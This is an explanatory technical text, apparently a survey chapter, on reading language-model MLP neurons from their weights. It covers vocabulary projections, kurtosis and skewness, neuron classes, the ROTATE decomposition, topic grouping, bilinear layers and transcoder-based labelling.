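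Later in the model, the stream holds less about the current token and more about what may come next, so it makes more sense to project input weights with the unembedding matrix. The top tokens are then the ones that activate the neuron when they are already likely continuations. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B that has *well* and similar tokens on its input side. In their sample of text, it fired most strongly on *Oh*, followed by *, well*. Someone who took the list as a description of the current token would have expected the neuron to fire on *well* itself.

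Some models, such as GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same vector for a token in the input and for that token as a candidate for the next word. Both projections then give the same list, so the neuron's depth in the model is the best clue to which of the two readings is right. With untied embeddings, the two matrices give different lists. The embedding matrix's list is reliable only where the stream still resembles the input vectors, and the unembedding matrix's list only where the stream has come to resemble the output vectors. Avrahamy and colleagues chose their layers accordingly. In Gemma they used layers 4 and 18, relying on the tied embeddings for layer 4. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they used layers 18 and 22, where they expected the stream to be closest to the unembedding matrix.

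### Telling a meaningful list from an accidental one

Any vector, even one of random numbers, has 50 top-scoring tokens, and an explainer model will usually produce a label for them. The label is therefore poor evidence that the list means anything. The other 255,950 scores help show whether it does. A random vector's scores should form something close to a bell curve, with the top tokens at the end of a smooth tail. If a neuron really promotes a specific group of tokens, those tokens should score well above the rest.

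Two statistics measure this. Let μ be the average of the scores in z and σ their standard deviation:

skewness = average of ((z − μ) / σ)³

excess kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

The fourth power makes a few extreme scores count for far more than thousands of ordinary ones. Subtracting 3 sets the value for a Gaussian, the standard bell curve, to zero. Some papers, including Gurnee and colleagues', don't subtract 3, so their kurtosis for a Gaussian is 3. Vocabulary kurtosis is the kurtosis of a vocabulary projection. Skewness keeps the sign of each score's deviation from the mean, so it is positive if the extreme tokens are at the top and negative if they are at the bottom.

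Take 1,000 tokens, of which 10 score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.0995, so each of the ten lies 9.95 standard deviations above the average. The fourth power of 9.95 is about 9,800. Ten such values spread over 1,000 tokens contribute 98, the other 990 contribute almost nothing, and subtracting 3 leaves an excess kurtosis of about 95. Other patterns give very different results:

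| Scores of 1,000 tokens | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 score 1, the rest 0 | 9.8 | 95 |
| 10 score −1, the rest 0 | −9.8 | 95 |
| 5 score 1, 5 score −1, the rest 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 500 score 1, 500 score −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 scores 1, the rest 0 | 31.6 | 995 |

The last row shows that a high kurtosis doesn't always indicate a concept. Vocabularies contain "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in training and can have extremely long vectors. A single glitch token can produce an enormous kurtosis, so Avrahamy and colleagues exclude the known ones. Gurnee and colleagues compute the statistics on cosines, which are dot products divided by the lengths of both vectors, so the length of a token's vector has no effect.

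Kurtosis also ignores what the tokens mean. Ten names of horses and ten unrelated word fragments would both score 95. To check whether the statistic tracks meaning in practice, Avrahamy and colleagues used "concept vectors", neurons that another team had picked out in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median concept vector had higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. This test is somewhat circular, because concept vectors are neurons whose projections show a single coherent concept. However, removing them also made the models worse at producing knowledge about that concept, which a coherent list of tokens alone would not explain.

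Avrahamy and colleagues found that high kurtosis in OLMo-2-7B rose sharply early in training and was concentrated in the middle and final layers. Low kurtosis is harder to interpret. The neuron could respond to several concepts whose tokens are mixed together in one list, or it could do something that tokens can't describe.

### Neurons that promote, suppress and divide

Gurnee and colleagues used these statistics to sort the neurons of five GPT-2 medium models trained the same way from different random starting points. They had first used automated tests for properties such as capital letters or digits to collect the sets of tokens that some neurons affect, and saw three patterns.

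Prediction neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. Their projections have high kurtosis and positive skewness. One promotes years between 1700 and 2050. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skewness. One lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary into two large groups, promoting one and suppressing the other. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. High kurtosis doesn't identify these neurons, as the table's row with 500 tokens on each side shows, so the researchers looked for high variance in the scores instead.

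All five models had a similar layout. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, then gave way quite suddenly to suppression neurons in the last layers. GPT-2's tied embeddings could have produced this pattern, so the team repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same thing. They concluded that the 2022 paper's title was only partly right, because late MLP layers build predictions by suppressing concepts as well as promoting them.

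Gurnee and colleagues classified the neurons by their weights, then ran the models on text and found a pattern that the token lists could not have shown. Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. For example, the neuron that lowers the scores of years is most active just before a year. The researchers think such neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a well-calibrated probability. On this account, "suppresses years" correctly describes the neuron's effect, but it would be wrong to infer that the neuron is active where years are out of place.

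These classes leave out most neurons. Gerstner and Schütze report that Gurnee and colleagues' classification covers only 1% to 5% of them. The 2024 study also found neurons that act mainly through the final normalisation and barely change the relative scores of tokens. For neurons in early and middle layers, the bigger problem is that their effect on the final scores may be a minor part of what they do.

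Oh and colleagues tried to measure how large that part is. They trained three copies of a 405-million-parameter model with ungated neurons, ran them on text, and recorded each neuron's effect wherever it fired. They counted a neuron as affecting the next token if it moved the scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the two leading candidates. Only about one neuron in twelve did so, and five-sixths of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven in ten moved the scores by less and mostly acted on the input weights of neurons in later layers. Twelve layers later, a neuron's contribution was only about a fifth of what it would have been if nothing had changed it.

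The count depends on the cut-off, and the models are small ones that the team trained itself. A neuron below the cut-off can also have an accurate token list, but one that describes a small effect on the output. Still, the result fits the layout that Gurnee and colleagues found and is a good reason to trust output lists more in late layers.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Comparing a neuron's input and output weights directly adds information to their separate token lists. It doesn't require a vocabulary, so it works even for directions that don't correspond to any token. For example, if a plain neuron has input weights of length 1 and the stream contains 4 units of that direction, the activation is 4. If the output weights are 0.5 times the input weights, the neuron adds 2 units, leaving 6 in the stream. If they are −0.5 times the input weights, it removes 2 units,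 leaving 2. If they are perpendicular to the input weights, the neuron adds a vector in another direction and the 4 units don't change.

The cosine of the angle between the vectors distinguishes these cases. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron that adds more of what it detects an enrichment neuron, and one that removes what it detects a depletion neuron. A gated neuron has two vectors on the input side, so they compare both with the output vector, which gives six classes. They treat vectors as perpendicular if the cosine is between −0.5 and 0.5, or an angle of 60 to 120 degrees. Whether the gate vector points toward or away from the output vector doesn't matter here, because reversing both the in vector and the output vector changes nothing.

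| Class | In vector and output vector | Gate vector and output vector | Example from OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | same line | promotes *review* where *review* is already likely |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | perpendicular | promotes *well* after *Oh* |
| Depletion | opposite | same line | mostly removes *again* |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | perpendicular | promotes *these* where *today* or *nowadays* is likely but *these* is not |
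| Proportional change | perpendicular | same line | promotes *when* where words about time are likely but *when* is not |
| Orthogonal output | perpendicular | perpendicular | promotes *there* where a word like *here* or *therein* is likely |

Surprisingly, the conditional depletion neuron promotes a word, *these*. Its input weights respond when the stream points away from *these*, and the neuron then reduces that negative amount, which raises *these*. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the neuron exists because of the phrase *these days*.

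They also noticed that the gate and in vectors, although nearly perpendicular, often have similar tokens on their lists. This is possible because one token can be similar to both vectors. If the gate vector is (1, 0) and the in vector is (0, 1), a token with the vector (1, 1) has a cosine of about 0.7 with each. The neuron detects the same concept in two ways and fires strongly and positively only if the input matches both vectors. A token on both lists is better evidence about the neuron's input than a token on only one.

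Classifying neurons this way needs only the weights, so Gerstner and Schütze could do it for every neuron in 12 gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal class, as did half of those in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the typical neuron strengthens what it reads in the early-middle layers and tends to weaken it in the last layers. The researchers suggest that the early-middle neurons add facts related to a concept that is already present. For example, a neuron that reads *Ireland* might write *Dublin*. This would explain why the cosines are rarely close to 1, but the researchers had not tested it by disabling the neurons.

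For the six examples in the table, they also projected the weights onto the vocabulary and looked at strong activations in 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. All six neurons come from the last layers and belong to the prediction or suppression type. For five of them, they chose the neuron with the highest vocabulary kurtosis in its class, so these are the neurons on which this approach was most likely to work.

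Models with plain neurons look quite different. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons that fire most often have almost opposite input and output weights and are mostly in the first quarter of the network. They couldn't explain this. In Oh and colleagues' 405-million-parameter models, 83% of neurons write against the direction that activates them, and the exceptions among the strongest pairs are in the last layers. Gated models have nearly the reverse order. The 83% figure is based on the average response to text, but in Oh and colleagues' small and medium models, the weights alone gave the same sign for 96% to 99% of neurons.

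They also tested whether the model learns the pairing. Partway through training, they shuffled the output vectors, giving each neuron another neuron's output weights, and then continued training. Each output vector turned towards the one its new input weights had in a copy of the model trained without the shuffle, while the input weights hardly moved. The angle between a neuron's input and output weights therefore reflects training, and a description that mentions only one of them omits something the model learned.

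In gated models, the sign of that angle is less reliable because it assumes an open gate. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) examined what happens when the gate value is negative. A neuron that strengthens a direction when its gate is open subtracts a little of that direction when the gate is closed, because SiLU dips slightly below zero. Gerstner and Schütze had described this reversal for single neurons. Dam and Gopalakrishnan added up its effect in ten gated models and found that it is common. At a given token, 62% to 83% of gates are closed, and 53% to 91% of the neurons in the middle layers are strengthening neurons. These shares are higher than Gerstner and Schütze's because they include every neuron with a positive alignment, however weak. The next MLP layer removes 15% to 46% of an average direction in the stream. Closed gates account for all of this removal in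 seven of the ten models and for 66% to 90% of it in the other three.

To test the explanation, they continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. In the original model, the contributions of neighbouring layers partly cancel each other, with an average cosine of −0.184. The average rose to +0.021 after the change, but only to −0.170 after the same training with the gate function unchanged. So a neuron whose weights indicate that it strengthens *review* may very slightly weaken it most of the time.

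## Splitting the weights of a neuron that mixes several concepts

A vocabulary projection gives each token one score, so the tokens for all of a polysemantic neuron's concepts are ranked in a single list. Suppose a weight vector in Gemma-2-2B is the sum of a strong direction for riding, a weaker one for platforms, and many small ones. Each token's score is then the sum of its scores in those directions. If the riding direction gives *ride* a score of 8, the platform direction gives *platform* a score of 3, and the small directions give all 256,000 tokens normally distributed random scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, then about 8 unrelated tokens will score above 8 by chance, and about 17,000 will score above 3. Someone reading the top 50 tokens would see *ride* and probably miss *platform*.

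ROTATE, a method Avrahamy and colleagues published in 2026, tries to recover the separate directions. In the gate vector of neuron 6528 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, it found one direction for *ride*, *riding* and *ridden*, one for *platform*, and one for *school*, which makes the neuron less likely to fire. The researchers call these directions vocabulary channels.

They also checked whether a reader could have found the same tokens in the ordinary list. For 20 gate vectors, 97% of the channels' top tokens ranked below the first 200 in the neuron's own projection, so a reader would miss them in the single list. But their median rank was about 122,000, close to the 128,000 expected for tokens picked at random, so the ranks don't show that the neuron has anything to do with these tokens. Showing a connection requires testing the neuron's behaviour.

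### How ROTATE finds one direction

ROTATE looks for a vector v that stays similar to the neuron's weight vector w but has a more sharply peaked token list. It uses vocabulary kurtosis to measure the peak, because the concept vectors in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B had unusually high values. The search minimises this loss:

loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards a sharp peak, and the rest is a penalty that grows as v turns away from w. Without the penalty, the search could settle on any sharply peaked direction in the vocabulary, even one unrelated to the neuron.

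The number λ sets how much kurtosis counts relative to cosine. In the researchers' trials, 0.3 gave the best balance. At that value, doubling (1 + kurtosis) lowers the loss by 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.21. The search will therefore accept a doubling as long as the cosine term raises the loss by less than 0.21.

To move v, ROTATE reflects w in a mirror and adjusts the angle of the mirror. The mirror is a Householder reflection, which a single vector h defines:

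v = w − 2 · (w · h) / (h · h) · h

For example, if w is (0.8, 0.6) and h is (1, −1), then w · h is 0.2 and h · h is 2. The formula subtracts 0.2 times h from w, which gives (0.6, 0.8). The new vector has the same length as w, and its cosine similarity with w is 0.96.

ROTATE starts with random numbers for h and changes them in up to 3,000 small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A true rotation takes two reflections, but one reflection can turn w into any other vector v of the same length (with h = w − v). Avrahamy and colleagues found that using two made practically no difference.

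### Finding the other directions

Running the search again from a new random h mostly leads back to the same channel. After each round, the researchers therefore find the tokens whose scores lie far from the average (more than four standard deviations in their best setting) and set those tokens' scores to zero in all later rounds. A channel can then no longer gain kurtosis from these tokens, so the search has to find another group. The researchers also set the scores of glitch tokens to zero from the start.

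In a trial with 20 rounds per vector, the channels accounted for 78% of the weight vector's length with masking and 19% without it. Subtracting each direction from the vector before looking for the next one, which is the more usual approach in statistics, also did worse than masking.

The full method runs 50 rounds for each weight vector w. The sum of the resulting channels is very close to w, with a cosine above 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss makes every channel point partly towards w. If 50 vectors each had a cosine of 0.4 with w and otherwise pointed in random directions, their sum would also have a cosine of about 0.95 with w.

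However, the channels do not seem to depend much on the starting point. When Avrahamy and colleagues ran ROTATE four times on each of 50 gate vectors, matching channels from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9 and shared most of their top tokens.

The paper's figure of 3.8 GPU-hours for a Gemma layer is inconsistent with its appendix, which gives 11 minutes for one round on 5,000 neurons. At that rate, 50 rounds on the layer's 9,216 neurons would take about 18 hours.

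### Two behaviours in neuron 9005

The channels of neuron 9005, the Gemma neuron with opposite responses to code and to "it wasn't until 1817", suggest an explanation for both:

| | Code with comparisons | "it wasn't until 1817" |
|---|---|---|
| Gate vector | channel for *negative* | channel for *until* |
| In vector | channel for *negative* and *positive* | channel that points away from *until* |
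| in · x | +1.76 | −2.25 |
| Activation | +2.76 | −4.53 |
| Tokens promoted by the output vector | *negative*, *positive*; dashes; closing brackets in code | *wasn't*, *didn't*; *until*, *hasta*; *wait* |

Either gate channel can open the gate, and the in vector then sets the sign of the activation. On the output side, the channels for the two groups of tokens have skewness of opposite sign. The channel for *negative* and *positive* has a skewness of +4.6, so its meaningful tokens are at the top of its list and a positive activation promotes them. The channel for *wasn't* has a skewness of −4.1, so its meaningful tokens are at the bottom and a negative activation promotes them.

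All of these channels came from the weights, but Avrahamy and colleagues ran the model to find out which ones worked together. They report, for instance, that the *until* channel of the gate vector was active in all of the most negative examples. Someone with only the weights would have about 50 gate channels and 50 in channels, or about 2,500 possible pairs. In this neuron, shared tokens identify the right pairs, since *until* and *negative* each appear among both the gate channels and the in channels. The researchers did not test whether shared tokens identify the right pairs in neurons generally.

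### Testing the channels

ROTATE splits the weights without using any text. But Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote the descriptions scored below from each channel's top tokens and up to five texts that strongly activated the channel.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the gate channels of 100 random neurons in each of four layers. They counted a channel as faithful if 40 generated sentences that fit its description activated the neuron significantly more strongly, on average, than 40 unrelated ones. To test completeness, they took texts that strongly activate a neuron and found the channel most aligned with each text. They then gave a language model the text and five descriptions, four of them from other neurons, and asked it to pick the one that explained the activation. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

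For comparison, they took the 15 features that best matched each gate vector, using existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One set of descriptions for these features came from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, and the other was newly written in the same way as ROTATE's.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness** | | | | |
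| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAE, Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SAE, new descriptions | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| **Completeness** | | | | |
| ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SAE, Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SAE, new descriptions | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Random baseline | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

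The comparison with the newly described SAE features is the most useful one because the explainer had the same kinds of evidence in both cases, so ROTATE's better results must come from the directions themselves. But SAEs are a fairly weak baseline here because they are trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. The completeness test also somewhat favours ROTATE because it matches each text to the best of about 50 ROTATE channels but only the best of 15 SAE features.

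More than half of the Gemma channels failed the faithfulness test, even though the test is not strict. The random baseline passed about a fifth of the time, when only 5% should pass by chance at this significance level. A channel can also pass if its description fits only a small part of what activates the neuron, because the unrelated sentences in the test are only a sample of all other text.

Removing channels from the weights gives evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's wording. To remove a channel v of length 1, the researchers replace w with w − (w · v)v, then compare the neuron's activations before and after. Suppose w · v is 0.4 and a text gives w · x = 4 and v · x = 10. After the removal, the gate value on that text falls from 4 to 4 − 0.4 × 10 = 0. If another text also gives w · x = 4 but has v · x = 0, its gate value stays at 4.

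Real neurons behaved much like this. Removing the channel most aligned with a text pushed the activation towards zero, and removing other channels left it almost unchanged. This is partly because the researchers assigned each text to the channel with the largest v · x, which is the channel whose removal takes away the most. But that assignment didn't guarantee that a single channel would account for nearly the whole activation.

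A similar test on output weights used Patchscopes, a technique that inserts a vector into the model and collects the words the model generates. Removing a channel cut the share of its own tokens among those words by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised that share by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation.

Simpler ways of splitting the weights failed. One method took a neuron's top 50 tokens as the first channel, masked them, took the next 50 as the second, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons, it scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 4% for completeness, even though the explainer again saw example texts. FastICA, a standard algorithm that also looks for sharply peaked components, scored 0.25 and 18% when the researchers ran it on the token embeddings most similar to w.

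Avrahamy and colleagues had picked their four layers because they expected vocabulary projection to work well there. They later tested others:

| Model | Layer | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 2 | 47% | 41% |
| | 4 | 46% | 56% |
| | 8 | 45% | 44% |
| | 18 | 46% | 60% |
| | 24 | 43% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 50% | 41% |
| | 8 | 49% | 36% |
| | 18 | 71% | 55% |
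| | 22 | 58% | 49% |

Results were above chance in every layer, but the main completeness figures come from the two best layers tested in each model. In the other layers, completeness was 36% to 44%. Faithfulness in Gemma hardly varied with depth.

### Descriptions of whole neurons

A list of 50 channels is too long to serve as a label, so Avrahamy and colleagues had Gemini-2.0-Flash condense the descriptions of the first 25 channels of the gate vector and the first 25 of the in vector into at most 50 words. They did this separately for positive and negative activations, sorting the in channels by the sign of their skewness.

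The researchers compared the results with two kinds of description for 150 neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first was Transluce's published descriptions, which come from example texts. An explainer wrote the second from 20 top-activating texts and the top and bottom tokens of the neuron's gate and in vectors. A language model read a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and they counted a disagreement as a tie.

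Overall, ROTATE's descriptions won two to three times as often as competing descriptions. Against Transluce's, they did best on moderately strong activations, winning 63% to 69% of comparisons on texts ranked 100 to 500 by how strongly they activate the neuron. Against the combination of examples and token lists, they also did best outside the top activations, while the two were nearly tied on the top 100 texts from the Pile. Labels based on top examples may miss whatever activates a neuron less strongly, which would explain this pattern.

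ROTATE's own descriptions also use example texts, which complicates that conclusion. With 50 channels and up to five texts per channel, a neuron's descriptions can draw on up to 250 texts. The rival explainer was given 20 texts, all from the neuron's strongest activations. ROTATE may have won because its channels are a good way to choose varied examples. That would make it useful, but it wouldn't show that the weights can replace the examples.

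Testing descriptions written from the channels' tokens alone would settle this, but the paper doesn't include such a test. In the appendices, the researchers compare four ways of combining channel descriptions, but the explainer was given example texts when writing all of those descriptions. They did try the rival method with and without token lists, on only 20 neurons. Adding the lists raised the method's win rate against its other versions from 57.5% to 67.5% for positive activations, but lowered it from 61.8% to 47.1% for negative ones. The researchers used the version with token lists for both.

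The judge's instructions also favour broad descriptions. A description could win if any one of its themes fit the text, and the judge was told not to penalise it for the others. For example, ROTATE's description of a neuron in layer 12 won on a text where the neuron fired on *the*. The description mentions the word *the*, workplace interactions, code overrides, logins, compass directions and possibly female names, among other things. ROTATE's description of a neuron in layer 18 lists code, word fragments, Slavic languages and coupons, but it lost to "references to poetic forms, styles, or innovation" on a sentence about prose poems.

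Every text in the comparison activated the neuron, so a description could not lose by predicting activations that don't happen. The comparison therefore rewards recall but not precision, to use the terms from Huang and colleagues' test of OpenAI's labels. ROTATE's descriptions cover more of what activates a neuron, but these results don't show how often they would wrongly predict that a new text activates it.

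### Sorting one token list into topics

An earlier method, from *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models* (Lim and Lauw, 2023), keeps the neuron's single token list and groups the tokens using outside statistics. The idea comes from topic modelling, a family of techniques for finding groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents.

They take the 900 highest-scoring tokens of a neuron's projection and keep those that match common words in Wikipedia. (They treat the 900 lowest-scoring tokens as a separate list.) For each pair of words, they look up how strongly the two are associated in Wikipedia:

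NPMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ) / −log P(a, b)

Here P(a) is the probability of finding word a in a passage, and P(a, b) is the probability of finding both a and b. If each word occurs in 1% of passages and both occur together in 0.1%, the result is log(10) / log(1,000), or 0.33. Two words score 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they never occur apart.

The words now form a network in which strongly associated words are linked. Lim and Lauw split this network into groups by taking a well-connected word and up to 23 of its closest neighbours, setting them aside, and repeating with the remaining words. Within each group, an exact search finds the ten words with the highest total association, and these form a topic.

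For one neuron in the last part of GPT-2 small, the method produced a topic with *wholesale*, *price*, *demand* and *consumers*, another with colours and sizes, and a third about competition rounds and trophies. It also produced a much less convincing topic with *slip*, *run*, *straight*, *hands* and *ability*.

A list of several hundred words will contain some related words by accident. Lim and Lauw tested random lists and found almost six topics per list. Neurons in GPT-2 XL gave about nine, and their best topics were more coherent, with an average NPMI of 0.20 compared with 0.145 for the random lists. So the topics reflect something in the weights, but any single topic could easily be an accident.

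With the original LLaMA models, even this advantage disappeared. The best topics read directly from a neuron's output weights scored 0.103 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.094 in the 13-billion-parameter model, while random lists scored 0.099. Scores rose to between 0.12 and 0.13 only when the researchers first passed the neuron's output vector through all the later layers, which requires running part of the model on an artificial input.

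They suggest several reasons. They had to reassemble words from the pieces in each list because LLaMA's 32,000 tokens are mostly fragments, and many of those words may have been unrelated to the neuron. LLaMA's training text was also more varied than GPT-2's and included subjects that Wikipedia's statistics may not cover. Finally, LLaMA may spread each concept over more neurons.

Lim and Lauw's method needs a text collection, but it doesn't have to be Wikipedia, so they call the method "corpus-agnostic". The text shows which words belong together, and the model never reads it. Explainer models rely on similar knowledge, but in this method the knowledge is explicit, so the researchers could measure how often the method finds a pattern in noise.

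### MLPs whose weights split exactly

ROTATE's channels are approximate, and the gate function limits what they can explain. The response of a gated neuron is not a simple sum of the responses of its parts. Removing the gate function solves this problem. The neuron's activation is then just a product of two sums:

activation = (gate · x) × (in · x)

Layers made of such neurons are called bilinear. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that they would be easier to interpret. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced a way to split their weights, which Pearce, Dooms and colleagues developed further in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024).

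Their method starts from a direction u in the layer's output, such as the direction that raises the score of a particular token. Each neuron pushes the output along u by its activation times the overlap of its output weights with u. Adding up all the neurons gives an expression that contains only products of pairs of input coordinates. A symmetric matrix Q can hold all the coefficients, and standard linear algebra splits it into perpendicular directions e₁, e₂ and so on, called eigenvectors:

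output along u = xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure how much each direction matters and whether it raises or lowers the output. The equation is exact for every input, including those that no text would produce.

The smallest case is a layer with a single neuron whose gate vector is (1, 0) and whose in vector is (0, 1). Its activation is x₁x₂, which equals

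¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only the first input is present, say x = (3, 0), the two terms are 2.25 and −2.25, and they cancel. If x is (3, 2), they are 6.25 and −0.25, and the activation is 6. The neuron detects the combination of the two inputs, so neither is enough to activate it alone.

Pearce and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. One output feature activates on words such as *not* and *never* and raises the scores of *good*, *safe* and *nice*. Two eigenvalues of its matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. An input feature that promotes words such as *bad* affects both directions about equally, so its effects cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive direction outweighs the negative one, and the layer changes the expected *bad* to *good*. These two directions alone predicted the feature's strength with a correlation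 of 0.66 overall, and 0.76 where the feature was active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, but for most of the features they examined in three models, a two-direction approximation also had a correlation above 0.75 where the feature was active.

In a language model, this method still relies on text to choose the output direction u. In an image classifier for handwritten digits, each output direction stands for a known digit, so the method needs no data, and many of the main eigenvectors looked like pen strokes. In the middle of a language model, nobody knows in advance which output directions are meaningful. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which they had to train on the model's activations on text. How simple the weights look depends heavily on that training. When they trained an autoencoder 16 times longer, the average correlation for the two-direction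 approximation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only slightly.

The method also doesn't explain polysemantic neurons one at a time. A single bilinear neuron has at most two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, however many concepts it mixes, because it has only two input vectors. The decomposition becomes informative when it combines many neurons that write in the same direction, so the unit of explanation is no longer the individual neuron.

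Most current models have a gate function, so using this method requires training a new model or converting an existing one. Bilinear models seem to perform only slightly worse than models with a gate function. In small models trained on the same amount of text, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.321 for SwiGLU, and with equal training time the difference almost vanished. Pearce and colleagues also converted the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama by gradually making its gate function linear during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than when the model received the same training with its gate function unchanged. The converted model's weights can be split exactly, but they differ from the original model's weights.

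Even an exact split can leave concepts mixed, because the eigenvectors of Q are always perpendicular and the directions of concepts need not be. For example, if two related concepts both raise the output and their directions are 45 degrees apart, no set of perpendicular eigenvectors can include both directions.

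## Tracing what feeds a neuron, and the problem of context

A neuron's list of input tokens can be meaningless if the neuron depends on vectors that earlier neurons and attention heads write to the residual stream. One alternative is to compare the neuron's input weights with the output weights of those earlier neurons and heads.

### Connection strengths

Because the stream is a running sum, a later neuron's dot product with the stream is also a sum. Leaving out the normalisation step, it is

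in · x = in · embedding + a₁(in · out₁) + a₂(in · out₂) + … + whatever attention adds

Here a₁ is the activation of one earlier neuron and out₁ is its output weight vector. The dot product in · out₁ is the connection strength between the two neurons. It doesn't change after training, and anyone with the weights can calculate it. A gated neuron has two connection strengths with each earlier neuron, one for its gate vector and one for its in vector.

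Suppose a plain neuron has input weights (1, 2, −1). Neuron A, in an earlier layer, has output weights (1, 1, 0), so its connection strength is 1 + 2 = 3. Neuron B has output weights (0, 2, −1), so its connection strength is 4 + 1 = 5. On a text where A's activation is 2 and B's is 0, A adds 6 to the later neuron's sum and B adds nothing.

A list sorted by connection strength would put B first. But B might fire only on Chinese text, where some other input always pushes the later neuron's sum far below zero. B's connection would then never affect the model's output, so a good description of the later neuron would leave it out, but we couldn't learn this from the two dot products.

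Such connections are also hard to interpret when they run between neurons. A neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has connections with 165,888 earlier neurons, many of them polysemantic. If one of the strongest connections comes from a neuron that fires on both horse riding and school timetables, the reader still doesn't know which of the two matters to the layer-18 neuron.

### Transcoders

Most work on connection strengths therefore uses features from transcoders. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate one MLP layer of the original model, producing the same output from the same input. It has far more hidden units than the layer, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given token. The hidden units are the transcoder's features. Each has an encoder vector (its input weights) and a decoder vector (its output weights).

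Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, presented one of the first transcoders, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda presented another in the same year. Transcoders have an advantage over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for tracing connections. An SAE rewrites the activations at one point in the model, so the original MLP layer, with its activation function, still lies between the SAE features before it and those after it. Transcoder features take the layer's place. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one along the residual stream is then a simple product:

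contribution = activation of earlier feature × (decoder of earlier feature · encoder of later feature)

The activation depends on the input. The dot product is fixed, so researchers can study it without choosing an input.

However, like an SAE, a transcoder must be trained on activations from a lot of text, and the result is only an approximation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later MLP outputs. Their largest one for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features. When they replaced the model's MLP layers with it, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a set of fairly hard test prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that a transcoder could match a layer's outputs perfectly on its training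 text and still compute them differently.

### Labels from connections: WeightLens

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use the fixed connections to label features with a method called WeightLens, which needs no example texts or explainer model. They applied it to existing transcoders for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, one layer at a time from the first to the last.

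WeightLens first takes the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding. It converts each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average, and keeps tokens that score above 4 in GPT-2 or 4.5 in the other two models. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would exceed 4.5 by chance.

Next, it calculates the feature's connection strengths with all features in each earlier layer and keeps those with a z-score above 3. The feature inherits the tokens from the kept features' labels as further candidates. The threshold of 3 is much looser. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so about 22 in each earlier layer would exceed it by chance.

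The last step removes candidates that got through by accident. WeightLens runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps it only if the feature fires. It then merges forms of the same word, such as *prepares* and *preparing*, and the remaining words become the label. Researchers can also add the tokens that the feature promotes, found by projecting its decoder vector onto the vocabulary, but the single-token check can't confirm these.

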